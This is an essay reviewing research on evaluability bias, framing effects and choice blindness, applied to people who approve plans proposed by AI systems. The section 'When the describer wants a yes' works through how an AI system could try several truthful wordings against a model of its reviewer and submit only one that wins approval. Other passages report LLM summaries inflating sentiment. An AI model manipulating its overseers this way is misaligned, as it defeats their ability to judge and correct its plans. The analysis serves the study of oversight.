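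Donors show a similar pattern. Most people feel able to judge the share of a charity's money that goes on administration, but not the charity's cost-effectiveness. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* found that people shown a single charity gave according to its administration costs, while people shown two gave according to cost-effectiveness. Donors who neglect cost-effectiveness are not indifferent to it. The philosophical study *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) argues more generally that people may give little weight to a kind of value they care about very much if it is hard to evaluate.

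Polish can also raise ratings because it is easy to judge. In the "Dr. Fox" studies of teaching, students rated slick lecturers who offered little substance above duller ones who covered the material in depth. The education researcher Herbert Marsh suggested that students can recognise expressive delivery on its own, but would need a second lecture to notice how much the first one left out.

### How well the findings have held up

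The original studies used small samples of students, so the replications matter. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) registered their plan in advance and repeated three of Hsee's 1998 studies with 403 people. In one of these studies, a $45 scarf had originally made the giver seem more generous than a $55 coat, because the scarf was near the top of its price range and the coat near the bottom.

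| Study | Original effect | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts seen alone: scarf favoured | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Ice cream seen alone: smaller serving favoured | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Dinnerware seen alone: smaller set favoured | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Ice cream seen together: larger serving favoured | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware seen together: larger set favoured | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The surprising result, that people who see only one option favour the lesser one, replicated in all three studies. The obvious result, that people who see both favour the greater one, was weaker, and for the dinnerware the effect could have been zero. A 2025 conference talk on the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, discusses how to interpret this pattern. If people who see both sets do not clearly want the extra cups, perhaps they dislike owning a set with nine broken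 pieces, in which case favouring the smaller set would not be a mistake. This objection applies less to the ice cream result, because an underfilled cup does no harm to the ice cream in it.

Wong and Feldman (2025) got a similar result when they repeated Hsee's hiring study in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, with 896 people and salaries adjusted for inflation. When people saw one candidate, the one with better grades still got higher offers, but the effect was smaller (d = 0.46, compared with 1.28 in Hsee's study). When they saw both, the candidates were level (d = 0.05). Converted from an answer scale with $10,000 steps, the gap in pay was roughly $10,500 in separate evaluation and $1,000 in joint evaluation. Nearly all of the change came from the experienced candidate, whose offers rose when people saw both, but not enough to put that candidate ahead. Wong and Feldman think employers' tastes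 may have shifted since the 1990s.

Full reversals still occur. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* asked people how likely they would be to buy sweets from students raising money. When the 273 participants who passed an attention check saw two students, they were more likely to buy from the one further from the goal (5.90 against 4.73). When they saw only one, they were more likely to buy if that student was closer to the goal (5.78 against 5.33).

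Lemli and Landy (2025) ran the experiment most like plan approval, in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*. They asked people how ethical it would be to fund various cancer programmes. In each of nine pairs, one programme saved more patients but left them with a painful or distressing symptom, and the other saved fewer but spared them the symptom. Participants who saw the pairs side by side rated the programmes that saved more lives as more ethical (d = 0.49). Participants who saw the programmes one after another rated the two kinds the same (d = 0.02). The number of lives saved no longer affected the verdict in this second group, though the preference did not reverse.

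About half of the 249 people recruited failed a comprehension check, leaving 126, but the results were similar when everyone was included. The people who saw one programme at a time still saw the whole series, so they could have compared each programme with the earlier ones. A reviewer working through a queue of plans is in the same position, and remembering earlier plans may help them less than they expect.

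### What else a comparison changes

Hsee and Zhang extended the idea in *General Evaluability Theory* (2010), which explains when people respond to differences in something they care about, such as income or petrol prices. They respond when they can make a comparison or when they know the scale. For some things they need neither, because people have a built-in sense of what is good for them. Anyone can tell that a room is too cold without comparing it with other rooms, but people have to learn what counts as a large diamond. *When Is More Better?* adds that people respond less to quantity when they judge by feeling than when they calculate.

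Evaluability may not be the only cause of reversals. The hiring study shows only the difference H − E, so the result would be the same if E had grown in separate evaluation while H did not change. Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, make this criticism of most earlier research, in which two attributes always varied together. They distinguish evaluability from justifiability, which is how easily a person can defend letting an attribute count. Seeing options together can make it awkward to favour one for a poor reason.

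A study by Irwin and colleagues illustrates this second cause. People who had to choose between cleaner air in Denver and a video recorder for their television overwhelmingly chose the air, but when they saw each by itself, most offered to pay more for the recorder. Hsee suggested in 1996 that people indulge a preference they find hard to justify when it is unclear what they ought to do, and that a direct choice makes this clearer. Bazerman and colleagues similarly proposed that people in the neighbours' dispute want equal treatment but think they should take the larger sum, and that comparing the options strengthens their sense of what they should do. Hsee and colleagues accept that this could contribute to reversals, but it does not explain why a sentence about distortion figures would eliminate one.

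Comparison can also raise or lower the appeal of both options at once. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* summarises six experiments by Hsee and France Leclerc, in which better-than-average products looked less attractive side by side than alone, while worse-than-average products looked more attractive. Someone offered a company-paid trip to Paris would be delighted, but if they could choose between Paris and Hawaii, they might notice that Paris has no beach and Hawaii has no Eiffel Tower. When people see two poor products together, they notice the few merits each has over the other and stop comparing them with the better products they would otherwise have in mind.

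Most of this research uses two options, but adding a third changed the reversal between joint and separate evaluation in two of the three studies in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017). Such changes need not be irrational. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) show that if a person can estimate value only roughly, the best available strategy also uses how the options rank against one another, so new options change the choice. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue that it can be rational to construct a preference from the context, because the context often carries information. For example, a shopper learns something about what is normal from what a shop stocks, but this inference is sound only if nobody selected the stock to influence the shopper.

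### Which verdict deserves trust

One reason to trust the joint verdict more is that people who see both options know more. In the ice cream study, comparing the servings led people to the one that contained more. Hsee and colleagues also cite a study in which Frisch and Jones asked people to recall decisions that had turned out very well or very badly. The clearest difference in how people had made the two kinds of decision was whether they had considered alternatives.

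The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, calls this conclusion "far too simple". He agrees that people in separate evaluation disregard important characteristics they cannot assess. But he argues that in joint evaluation they can give too much weight to a characteristic that hardly affects anyone's experience, and that the contrast between the options can distort their judgment. He concludes that neither mode is reliable and that the better one depends on the purpose, such as serving consumers, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing.

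Hsee and colleagues describe how joint evaluation can mislead a loudspeaker buyer. In the shop, the buyer hears that an ugly pair sounds slightly better than a handsome pair, and takes the ugly pair home. At home, the buyer has no other pair to compare the sound with, but sees the ugly speakers every day. Hsee and Zhang later called this kind of error distinction bias, and FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one attempt to replicate it, with mixed results. Eldar Shafir has similarly noted that public officials compare scenarios when they write rules, but the cases those rules apply to usually arrive one at a time.

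This argument for separate evaluation depends on someone living with the outcome and judging it by how it feels. Hsee and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote that limits their analysis mainly to decisions meant to improve an experience. The argument is much weaker for a plan that kills birds or shortens lives, because the harm is the same whether or not anyone compares it with an alternative. A reviewer who cannot tell 2,000 deaths from 200,000 does not grasp the scale of the harm, and a comparison or a range would help.

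A different objection to joint evaluation does apply to such plans, because approval is a yes-or-no verdict on one plan and a comparison only ranks plans. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), a study of 15 people who evaluate the output of language models, one participant observed that bad outputs can still be ranked, and that the ranking has no bearing on whether the model's response is good. Together with Hsee and Leclerc's finding, this suggests that showing two bad plans side by side could lead to more false approvals than showing either alone. Ratings of single items and comparisons between items provide different information, and *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) finds that they work best together.

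Sunstein stresses that both modes are open to manipulation. Hsee's 1996 paper advises a job applicant who is stronger than a rival on something hard to judge to try to interview on the same day, and one who is stronger on something obvious to come on a different day. Neither has to say anything false. *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), an economist's response to Sunstein on Marginal Revolution, grants that a comparison can make a number seem important when it ought not to matter, but still favors having the full information.

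In a study by the economist John List, people valued ten good baseball cards more highly than the same ten with three poor cards added, but reversed their preference when they saw the two packages together. Experienced traders reversed less, according to Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018). Wong and Feldman suggest another way to settle the dispute in a particular case, which is to ask decision-makers what they are trying to achieve and see whether judging the options separately or together brings them closer to it.

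### A reviewer shown a single plan

This example and its figures are invented. A hospital asks an AI system to choose how to disinfect its wards. Plan A leaves no smell, but it leaves 0.9 milligrams of a lung irritant in each cubic metre of air. Plan B leaves 0.1 milligrams and a faint smell of bleach that lasts an hour. Some patients with asthma will need treatment at 0.9 milligrams, but none will at 0.1.

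If the manager sees only plan A, they read a small number in an unfamiliar unit, find nothing wrong with the rest, and approve the plan, which is a false approval. If they see only plan B, they read another small number, imagine patients complaining about the smell, and send the plan back, which is a false rejection. They make both errors even though they have read everything on the page and care more about lungs than about smells.

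Adding reference information would help, but the kind matters, because different statements could all be true and still lead the manager to different verdicts. If the presentation gives a legal limit of 1 milligram, both plans fall within it, and the manager is likely to treat them alike, as the students treated two scores above the average. If it states instead that hospital methods leave between 0.05 and 1 milligram, plan A is visibly close to the worst. If the range also covers methods for empty warehouses and runs up to 20 milligrams, plan A looks excellent again.

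An alternative works in the same way. Plan A's residue is nine times as high as plan B's, which is easy to notice when the manager sees the two together. Plan A is better in every respect than a plan C that leaves 3 milligrams and a strong smell, so the manager may approve A with more confidence after seeing it beside C than after seeing it alone. A comparison can also create a problem that didn't exist before. Suppose that plan D leaves 0.12 milligrams and no smell, and that the extra 0.02 would not affect any patient. A manager who sees B and D together may accept B's smell to avoid D's 20% higher residue. The manager would rightly have approved plan D without question if they had seen it alone.

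## Does the wording of an outcome change the verdict?

A reviewer can reasonably change a verdict after seeing a comparison, because they may learn something new about the options. Rewording a single outcome seems to add no new information. If description invariance holds, a reviewer judging a plan that would save 200 of 600 people should reach the same verdict whether they read about the 200 it would save or the 400 it would not.

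The best-known test is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme |
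|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: chosen by 72% | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody: chosen by 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die: chosen by 22% | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die: chosen by 78% |

The two sure programmes have the same result, and so do the two risky ones. Yet the share of students who chose the sure programme was 50 percentage points lower when the description gave the number of deaths.

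### Gains, losses and a reference point

Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point that feels neutral. People who read "200 people will be saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while people who read "400 people will die" tend to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

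The theory also assumes that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, so the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. Suppose, for illustration, that subjective value grows with the square root of the number of lives saved or lost. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200 ≈ 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the sure programme looks better. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, losing 400 people for certain scores −√400 = −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 scores −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3, so the gamble looks less bad. People therefore tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. Prospect theory adds that losses weigh more than equal gains, but this increases both loss figures in the same proportion, so the gamble still looks less bad.

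Tversky and Kahneman found that the way a problem is divided up can matter as much as its wording. They gave 150 students two decisions together. In the first, most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. 73% made both choices, and only 3% made the opposite pair. But the popular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether the student wins or loses. When another 86 students saw the combined totals, all of them chose the better pair. A coding agent that asks for approval one step at a time also splits up the decision, and the developer may accept a series of sensible steps that add up to a poor plan.

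A plan can also look safer if it is described as eliminating one part of a risk rather than reducing the whole risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked people about a vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it more when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains than when they read that it worked in half of cases.

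### Three kinds of framing effect

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which the wording changes how willing people are to gamble. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) distinguishes this from attribute framing and goal framing. Attribute framing describes one feature in positive or negative terms, as when a shop labels ground beef "80% lean" or "20% fat". People rate the beef higher under the first label, though no gamble is involved. Goal framing describes either the benefit of doing something or the drawback of not doing it. An AI system might tell a hospital manager that approving a new rota will shorten waits, or that rejecting it will keep them long. Meta-analyses of goal framing report very small effects, most of them not statistically significant.

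Attribute framing is hard to avoid when presenting outcomes, because almost any percentage can be stated positively or negatively. In an experiment in *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people chose between two drugs after reading, in positive or negative terms, how often research had replicated. When the rate was 92%, 93% of people chose the drug Trocamazor after reading the positive wording, compared with 42% after the negative wording. When the rate was 43%, the figures were 80% and 43%. Changing the wording moved choices by 37 to 51 percentage points, while more than doubling the rate moved them by 13 at most. Giving the rate as "2 of 5" did not remove the effect, though the wording made no significant difference when the rate was only 8%.

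Kühberger notes that attribute framing weakens or disappears when people can try the product, but someone reviewing an AI's plan usually has to decide before anyone can experience the outcome.

### How well the effect has held up

Kühberger puts the usual size of the risky-choice effect at about d = 0.60. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the Many Labs project, repeated 13 psychological effects with 36 samples totalling 6,344 people and found the same size for the disease problem. With an effect of that size, roughly 63% of people choose the sure programme under one wording and 37% under the other. This gap is about half that in the original study, but it is still enough to reverse the majority.

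The effect extends to moral questions. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments on moral judgment, with 49,564 participants, and found an effect of d = 0.50 when each person saw only one wording. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

A more basic challenge is that the original wording is incomplete. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean *at least* 200. If the same reader takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the two sure programmes no longer have the same outcome, and it makes sense to prefer only the first to the gamble. The psychologist David Mandel argued that this ambiguity produces much of the effect. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson tested his argument in *Exactly* (2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, and found that the effect persisted with more precise wording.

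Another way to remove the ambiguity is to state both halves of every outcome, so that everyone reads that 200 people will live and 400 will die. Most earlier studies found that this eliminated the effect. In 2024, DeKay and Dou found that some of it remained, but only 97 people had seen the complete descriptions. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, who made choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. This time many more than 97 people saw the complete descriptions, and the effect persisted. Incomplete descriptions still matter, since DeKay and Dou could amplify or reverse the effect by changing which half of each outcome they mentioned.

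There is less evidence on experts. Tversky and Kahneman reported the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, but gave no figures for either group. More information may reduce the effect of wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students could open cards with further facts before deciding. Those who opened at most one card showed a 19-point gap between the wordings, and those who opened more showed no clear gap. But the students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have been more careful and less susceptible from the start. The same study suggests that using an AI system to judge would not reliably remove the effect, since two of the six models still showed gaps of 28 to 66 points even with the cards.

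### A frame can be evidence

The argument so far has assumed that logically equivalent descriptions give a reader the same information. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie challenged this assumption in 2006, arguing that a speaker's choice of words reveals something about what the speaker knows. This is known as information leakage. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) sets out the evidence for it.

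When people describe something, they tend to mention whatever there is more of than usual or than before. They call a four-ounce cup holding two ounces of liquid "half empty" more often if someone has poured liquid out of a full cup than if someone has poured liquid into an empty one. Similarly, they are more likely to describe a new medical treatment by its survival rate if more patients survive with it than with the old one.

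People draw inferences from the choice of wording. They infer that a treatment is relatively effective when they read its survival rate instead of its mortality rate, and that a project is behind schedule when they read how much time the team has spent instead of how much is left. Leong and colleagues found in 2017 that such inferences are enough to produce attribute framing effects, and that blocking them makes the effects smaller. The inferences therefore help cause the change in verdict rather than just justifying it afterwards.

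If so, description invariance is the wrong test of rationality. McKenzie and colleagues propose asking whether a change in preference matches a reasonable change in belief. They compare framing to a drawing of two identical tabletops, one of which looks longer because of depth cues. A man who lost his sight at age three and regained it forty years later sees the two shapes as equal because his visual system makes poor use of cues that help other people judge real tables.

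The same reasoning may explain why verdicts change when people see an alternative. Sher and McKenzie repeated Hsee's hiring problem and asked students what range of programming experience they expected among all the applicants. The answers depended on which candidates the students had seen. When other students received those estimated ranges and each judged only one candidate, the reversal still appeared.

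People also infer information from default options. Those who learned that policymakers had made organ donation the default inferred that the policymakers favoured it. This inference was usually justified, because people who imagined setting the policy themselves tended to choose the default that matched their own view. An approval form with "Accept" already selected would probably also look like a recommendation.

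This is a strong defence of attribute framing in ordinary conversation. It also suggests that wording should stop mattering when people already have a benchmark. Someone who knows that 85% of patients survive the standard treatment can tell that a new one is worse, whether its description mentions the 80% who live or the 20% who die. Experts often have such benchmarks, but a reviewer of a new kind of plan may not. McKenzie and colleagues do not claim that all framing effects are rational, and for risky choices they refer readers to a separate account by Mandel.

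### When the describer wants a yes

A reader can learn from a frame only if the speaker would have chosen different words had the facts been different. Suppose that half of all plans are good, and that an honest describer uses positive wording for 80% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who sees positive wording should put the chance that the plan is good at

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%.

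Now suppose that the describer wants approval and words every plan positively. A positively worded plan then has a 50% chance of being good, the same as before the reviewer read the description. A reviewer who still treats positive wording as evidence of a good plan, as they could with honest describers, will be too confident in every plan. The same happens without any bad intent if a software template always reports success rates.

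A reviewer who suspected the motive behind a description could ignore its wording. McKenzie and colleagues point out that frames and defaults can even backfire when people distrust the motives behind them. But a reviewer can tell little from one accurate sentence about why someone chose it, and distrusting all positive wording would also mean losing the information that honest people's wording provides.

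The describer can also choose among many more than two wordings. Imagine a hospital plan under which 8% of emergency patients would wait longer than four hours, and suppose that the manager would reject it if fully informed. In a department with 100 patients a day, the system can truthfully write that 92% are seen in time, that eight people a day are not, or that 2,920 people a year are not. It can put the figure in the first line or the last. Let p be the share of equivalent descriptions under which the manager would approve. If the system picks one at random, the chance of a false approval is p. If it tries k independent descriptions and needs only one to succeed, the chance is

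1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Descriptions tried | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |

With p = 30% and five descriptions, a plan that would usually fail has an 83% chance of passing. A system with an accurate model of the manager could test all five on that model and submit only one that passes. The manager would then see a single page with no false statements.

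The formula assumes that each description has the same, independent chance of success, which is probably not quite true. Some plans have a flaw that no wording can hide, and some people are harder to sway. Wyszynski and Diederich (2023) found such differences between people in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, which gave the same people dozens or hundreds of versions of the disease problem. Suppose that p is 10% for half of the plans and 50% for the rest. The average is still 30%, but five attempts now succeed 69% of the time instead of 83%. In the extreme case, where 30% of plans pass under every wording and the others under none, trying more descriptions does not raise the success rate above 30%.

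Other departures from the assumption help the system. If three of its ten wordings would work and it tries five different ones, its chance of success rises to 92%. A system that learns from each failure could do better still. A manager who sees each attempt may remember the earlier versions and become suspicious, or may get tired and give in.

### What happens when AI writes the summary

Language models can change the tone of what they describe without being asked. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise product reviews and news interviews. Another model then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26% of cases on average.

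The researchers also tested whether such changes affect decisions. Seventy people read either original reviews of household products or summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original, and the summaries raised the price they would pay by 4.5%. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers had picked examples with extreme changes. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, only about 4% of the review summaries were positive when the original was not. The most common change was from positive to neutral.

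The experiment therefore shows how large an effect a favourable distortion can have when it occurs, but gives little evidence of how often it would occur. A peer reviewer objected that there were no human summaries for comparison, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not tell whether people would have done better. The result is also not strictly a framing effect, because the summaries could omit complaints as well as reword them, and a reader who trusts a summary that omits the faults is misinformed. Most of the models were small, and one, GPT-3.5-turbo, was already old, so the rates may differ for current systems. None of the 18 remedies the researchers tried worked for every model and task.

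Summaries may favour the describer more where readers most need accuracy. *Soft Deception by Design*, a study of AI summaries of hotel reviews, found that the summaries inflated sentiment most for lower-quality hotels and those with few reviews. A neutral tone can also mislead, as Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment with 144 people, where AI summaries of polarised online discussions made opinion seem more balanced than it was.

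Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four disputed health topics. The researchers controlled the slant of the AI summaries, which stressed benefits on some pages and harms on others, while a third set of pages had no summary. People who read about benefits became more favourable than those who saw no summary (d = 0.25), and people who read about harms became less favourable (d = −0.27). Only the harm summaries clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. The benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic and on those who trusted AI more. Because the benefit and harm summaries contained different facts, which is known as emphasis framing, part of their effect may be ordinary learning.

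## Do people notice when they are shown an outcome they did not choose?

A harsher test than rewording a plan is to swap the outcome after someone has chosen, present the new one as their choice, and see whether they object. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden first tried this with a card trick. Most people did not object, and many explained why they had chosen something they had rejected. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

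### A switched photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter held up two photographs, the participant pointed to one, and the experimenter laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In some trials the participant picked it up and explained the choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. The experimenter took about two seconds to slide this hidden card across while covering the original with a sleeve, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected.

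Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair of faces, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. Some saw fairly similar faces, and others saw dissimilar ones. Excluding two people who saw how the trick worked, there were 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time, even though any sign that something was wrong counted as noticing. Participants with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but still no more than 27% when the faces were dissimilar. Overall, similarity made no difference.

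Suspicion reported afterwards is harder to interpret. After the last pair, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, then explained the trick and asked whether the participant had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes picked out the photographs they thought had changed. Counting these claims raises the figure to 26%, but the experimenters would have added only one case if they had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd. People may have kept quiet until someone asked them directly, or they may have claimed to have noticed something they had missed. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if someone swapped their choices in an experiment like this.

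Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between participants' explanations for faces they had chosen and for rejected faces that had been swapped in. Some explanations praised a feature that the new face had and the original lacked. Others could refer only to the original, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many explanations would have fitted either face.

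### From jam to pensions

Strangers' faces are hard to remember, and these choices had no consequences. Later experiments applied the method to more familiar and more serious matters. *Self-delivered misinformation*, for example, applied it to witnesses' answers about a filmed kidnapping.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket. Their jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so turning a jar over swapped one jam or tea for another. The 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, then sampled their favourite again and explained their choice. They noticed about 14% of swaps immediately. The figure rises to about a third if it includes swaps that shoppers later claimed to have noticed and those where they remarked that the second sample seemed stronger or sweeter. Even when the experimenters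 swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed less than half of the time by any measure. Half of the shoppers expected to take home the product they chose, but they were no more likely to notice a swap. With tea, they noticed 20% of swaps, while shoppers who expected no gift noticed 46%.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing two statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree strongly that it should. Participants immediately corrected 34% of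 the reversals of abstract principles and 49% of those on current issues, usually assuming that they had misread something. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale.

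*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test, run online before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. A program moved two of each person's twelve answers just across the midpoint of the scale. Participants then rated their confidence in the answers they were shown and said whether they wanted to change them. They asked to change 45% of the altered answers, but also about 7% of the unaltered ones, so some of the 45% probably reflects people changing their minds. They noticed only about a quarter of the changes to opinions they had held weakly.

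*Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports the experiment most like an altered plan. People in Ireland built imaginary pension portfolios of three to six funds from a brochure. The experimenters took away the brochure and answer sheet, and about five seconds later showed them the portfolio on a screen. In two of the five rounds, the experimenters had swapped one of the funds. Of the 98 people in the analysis, 24.5% noticed when the new fund was similar to the old one. Of those who went on to the second altered round, 33.8% noticed a fund with a very different level of risk. The experiment ended for anyone who noticed a swap, so McLaughlin and Somerville could only estimate the overall detection rate, at between 28.5% and 37.2%.

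Each extra fund in the portfolio lowered the chance of noticing by about 6 percentage points. Each extra minute spent choosing raised it by 4 points, and each extra correct answer on a financial quiz raised it by 8. Half of the participants had read a warning that employers might change people's pension choices without their consent, but the warning did not make them more likely to notice.

| Altered choice | Noticed at once | Noticed by any measure |
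|---|---|---|
| Faces | 13% | 26% |
| Jam | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | 14% | 32% |
| Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Current moral issues | 49% | 50% |
| Political opinions, online | – | 45% |
| One fund in a pension portfolio | – | 29–37% |

People can miss a swap in more than one way, judging by what they said afterwards. In 62% of the missed pension swaps, the participant described the fund they had originally chosen, as if they had not taken in the new one. In 20%, they gave details that contradicted their original choice, such as praising Asian markets after choosing a fund of American and European bonds. These are the only cases in which participants seem to have adopted a new preference. The remaining responses were too vague to classify.

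### Effects on the next choice

Accepting an outcome they did not choose can change what people choose later. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people, then had them choose from the same pairs again without any swaps. When they had received the face they chose, they chose it again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they repeated their original choice only 56.6% of the time. If they had missed the swap, this fell to 43.8%, so they chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not. At the end, they rated the originally rejected faces one by one, and rated those they had received in a swap higher than the others (5.2 against 4.6 out of 10).

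Participants might have come to like the rejected faces just by looking at them for longer. To check, Johansson and colleagues had 20 other people look for ten seconds at a face they knew they had rejected. These people repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% in a group of 20 who had received the rejected face in a swap. Believing they had chosen the face therefore seems to have mattered more than looking at it for longer. This fits the view that people partly construct their preferences, in this case by inferring what they like from what they think they chose.

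*From change blindness to choice blindness* (Johansson, Hall and Sikström, 2008) reports that participants in a computer version of the experiment often later remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen.

Stronger commitments may be harder to change. A Swedish experiment found that reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions, but Rieznik and colleagues could not reproduce this in Argentina. The researchers' program told participants that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. Only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

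People can also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people rejected, with great confidence, an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action, and that this changed their later preferences. In plan approval, this would be a false rejection.

### Noticing without saying so

These detection rates depend on what people report. Someone who notices the wrong photograph may not say so, because they think they made a mistake, assume the swap is part of the experiment, or are reluctant to accuse the experimenter. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) looked for this unreported noticing by measuring people's pupils, which widen in response to surprise.

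In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer. In eight of 30 trials, the computer then displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds before they explained their choice. Participants remarked on 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and gave them a sheet showing all the pairs. Participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs, and 83% of those they had not remarked on. They wrongly picked only 3% of the others. Their pupils had widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, whether or not they had remarked on the swap.

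Of the ten people who had never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for the picture on the screen. People can therefore offer reasons for an outcome they know they did not choose.

The evidence for silent noticing is weaker with women's faces in black and white, as in the original study. In a second experiment, 23 people remarked on 60% of such swaps, but later identified only 29% of those they had not mentioned. Suppose that the same share of the unmentioned swaps in the 2005 experiment had been silently noticed. Participants would then have noticed

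13% + 0.29 × 87% ≈ 38%

of the swaps, so they would still have missed most of them.

The pupil measurements do not settle the dispute. With faces, people's pupils also widened after swaps that they neither mentioned nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues interpret this as surprise. Pärnamets and colleagues, who found a similar effect in 2023, attributed it to mental effort by people who were unaware of the swap. Johansson and colleagues had argued in 2013 that people were truly unaware, partly because early measurements showed no pupil response to missed swaps. Both later studies found such a response. The Argentine data are just as ambiguous. Participants' confidence averaged 74 out of 100 for altered answers that they let stand and 80 for genuine answers of similar strength. The difference could reflect either conscious or unconscious doubt.

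The memory test has a weakness too. Someone who has just learned about the swaps and sees both pictures side by side may be able to work out which one they would have chosen, even if they noticed nothing at the time.

Grassi and colleagues also criticise the design of earlier experiments. A convincing magic trick gives people good reason to doubt their memory, because otherwise they would have to believe that a photograph changed as it crossed the table. If the two options are similar, people may also change their minds or not care enough to complain. People notice changes much more often when the choice is familiar or personal. Children choosing between chocolate brands they knew noticed about 85% of swaps, and people shown altered versions of their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, noticed almost all the changes. Trust also matters. Marchant and colleagues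 (2025) report that people detect more changes when the experimenter seems incompetent.

### People who compare AI answers

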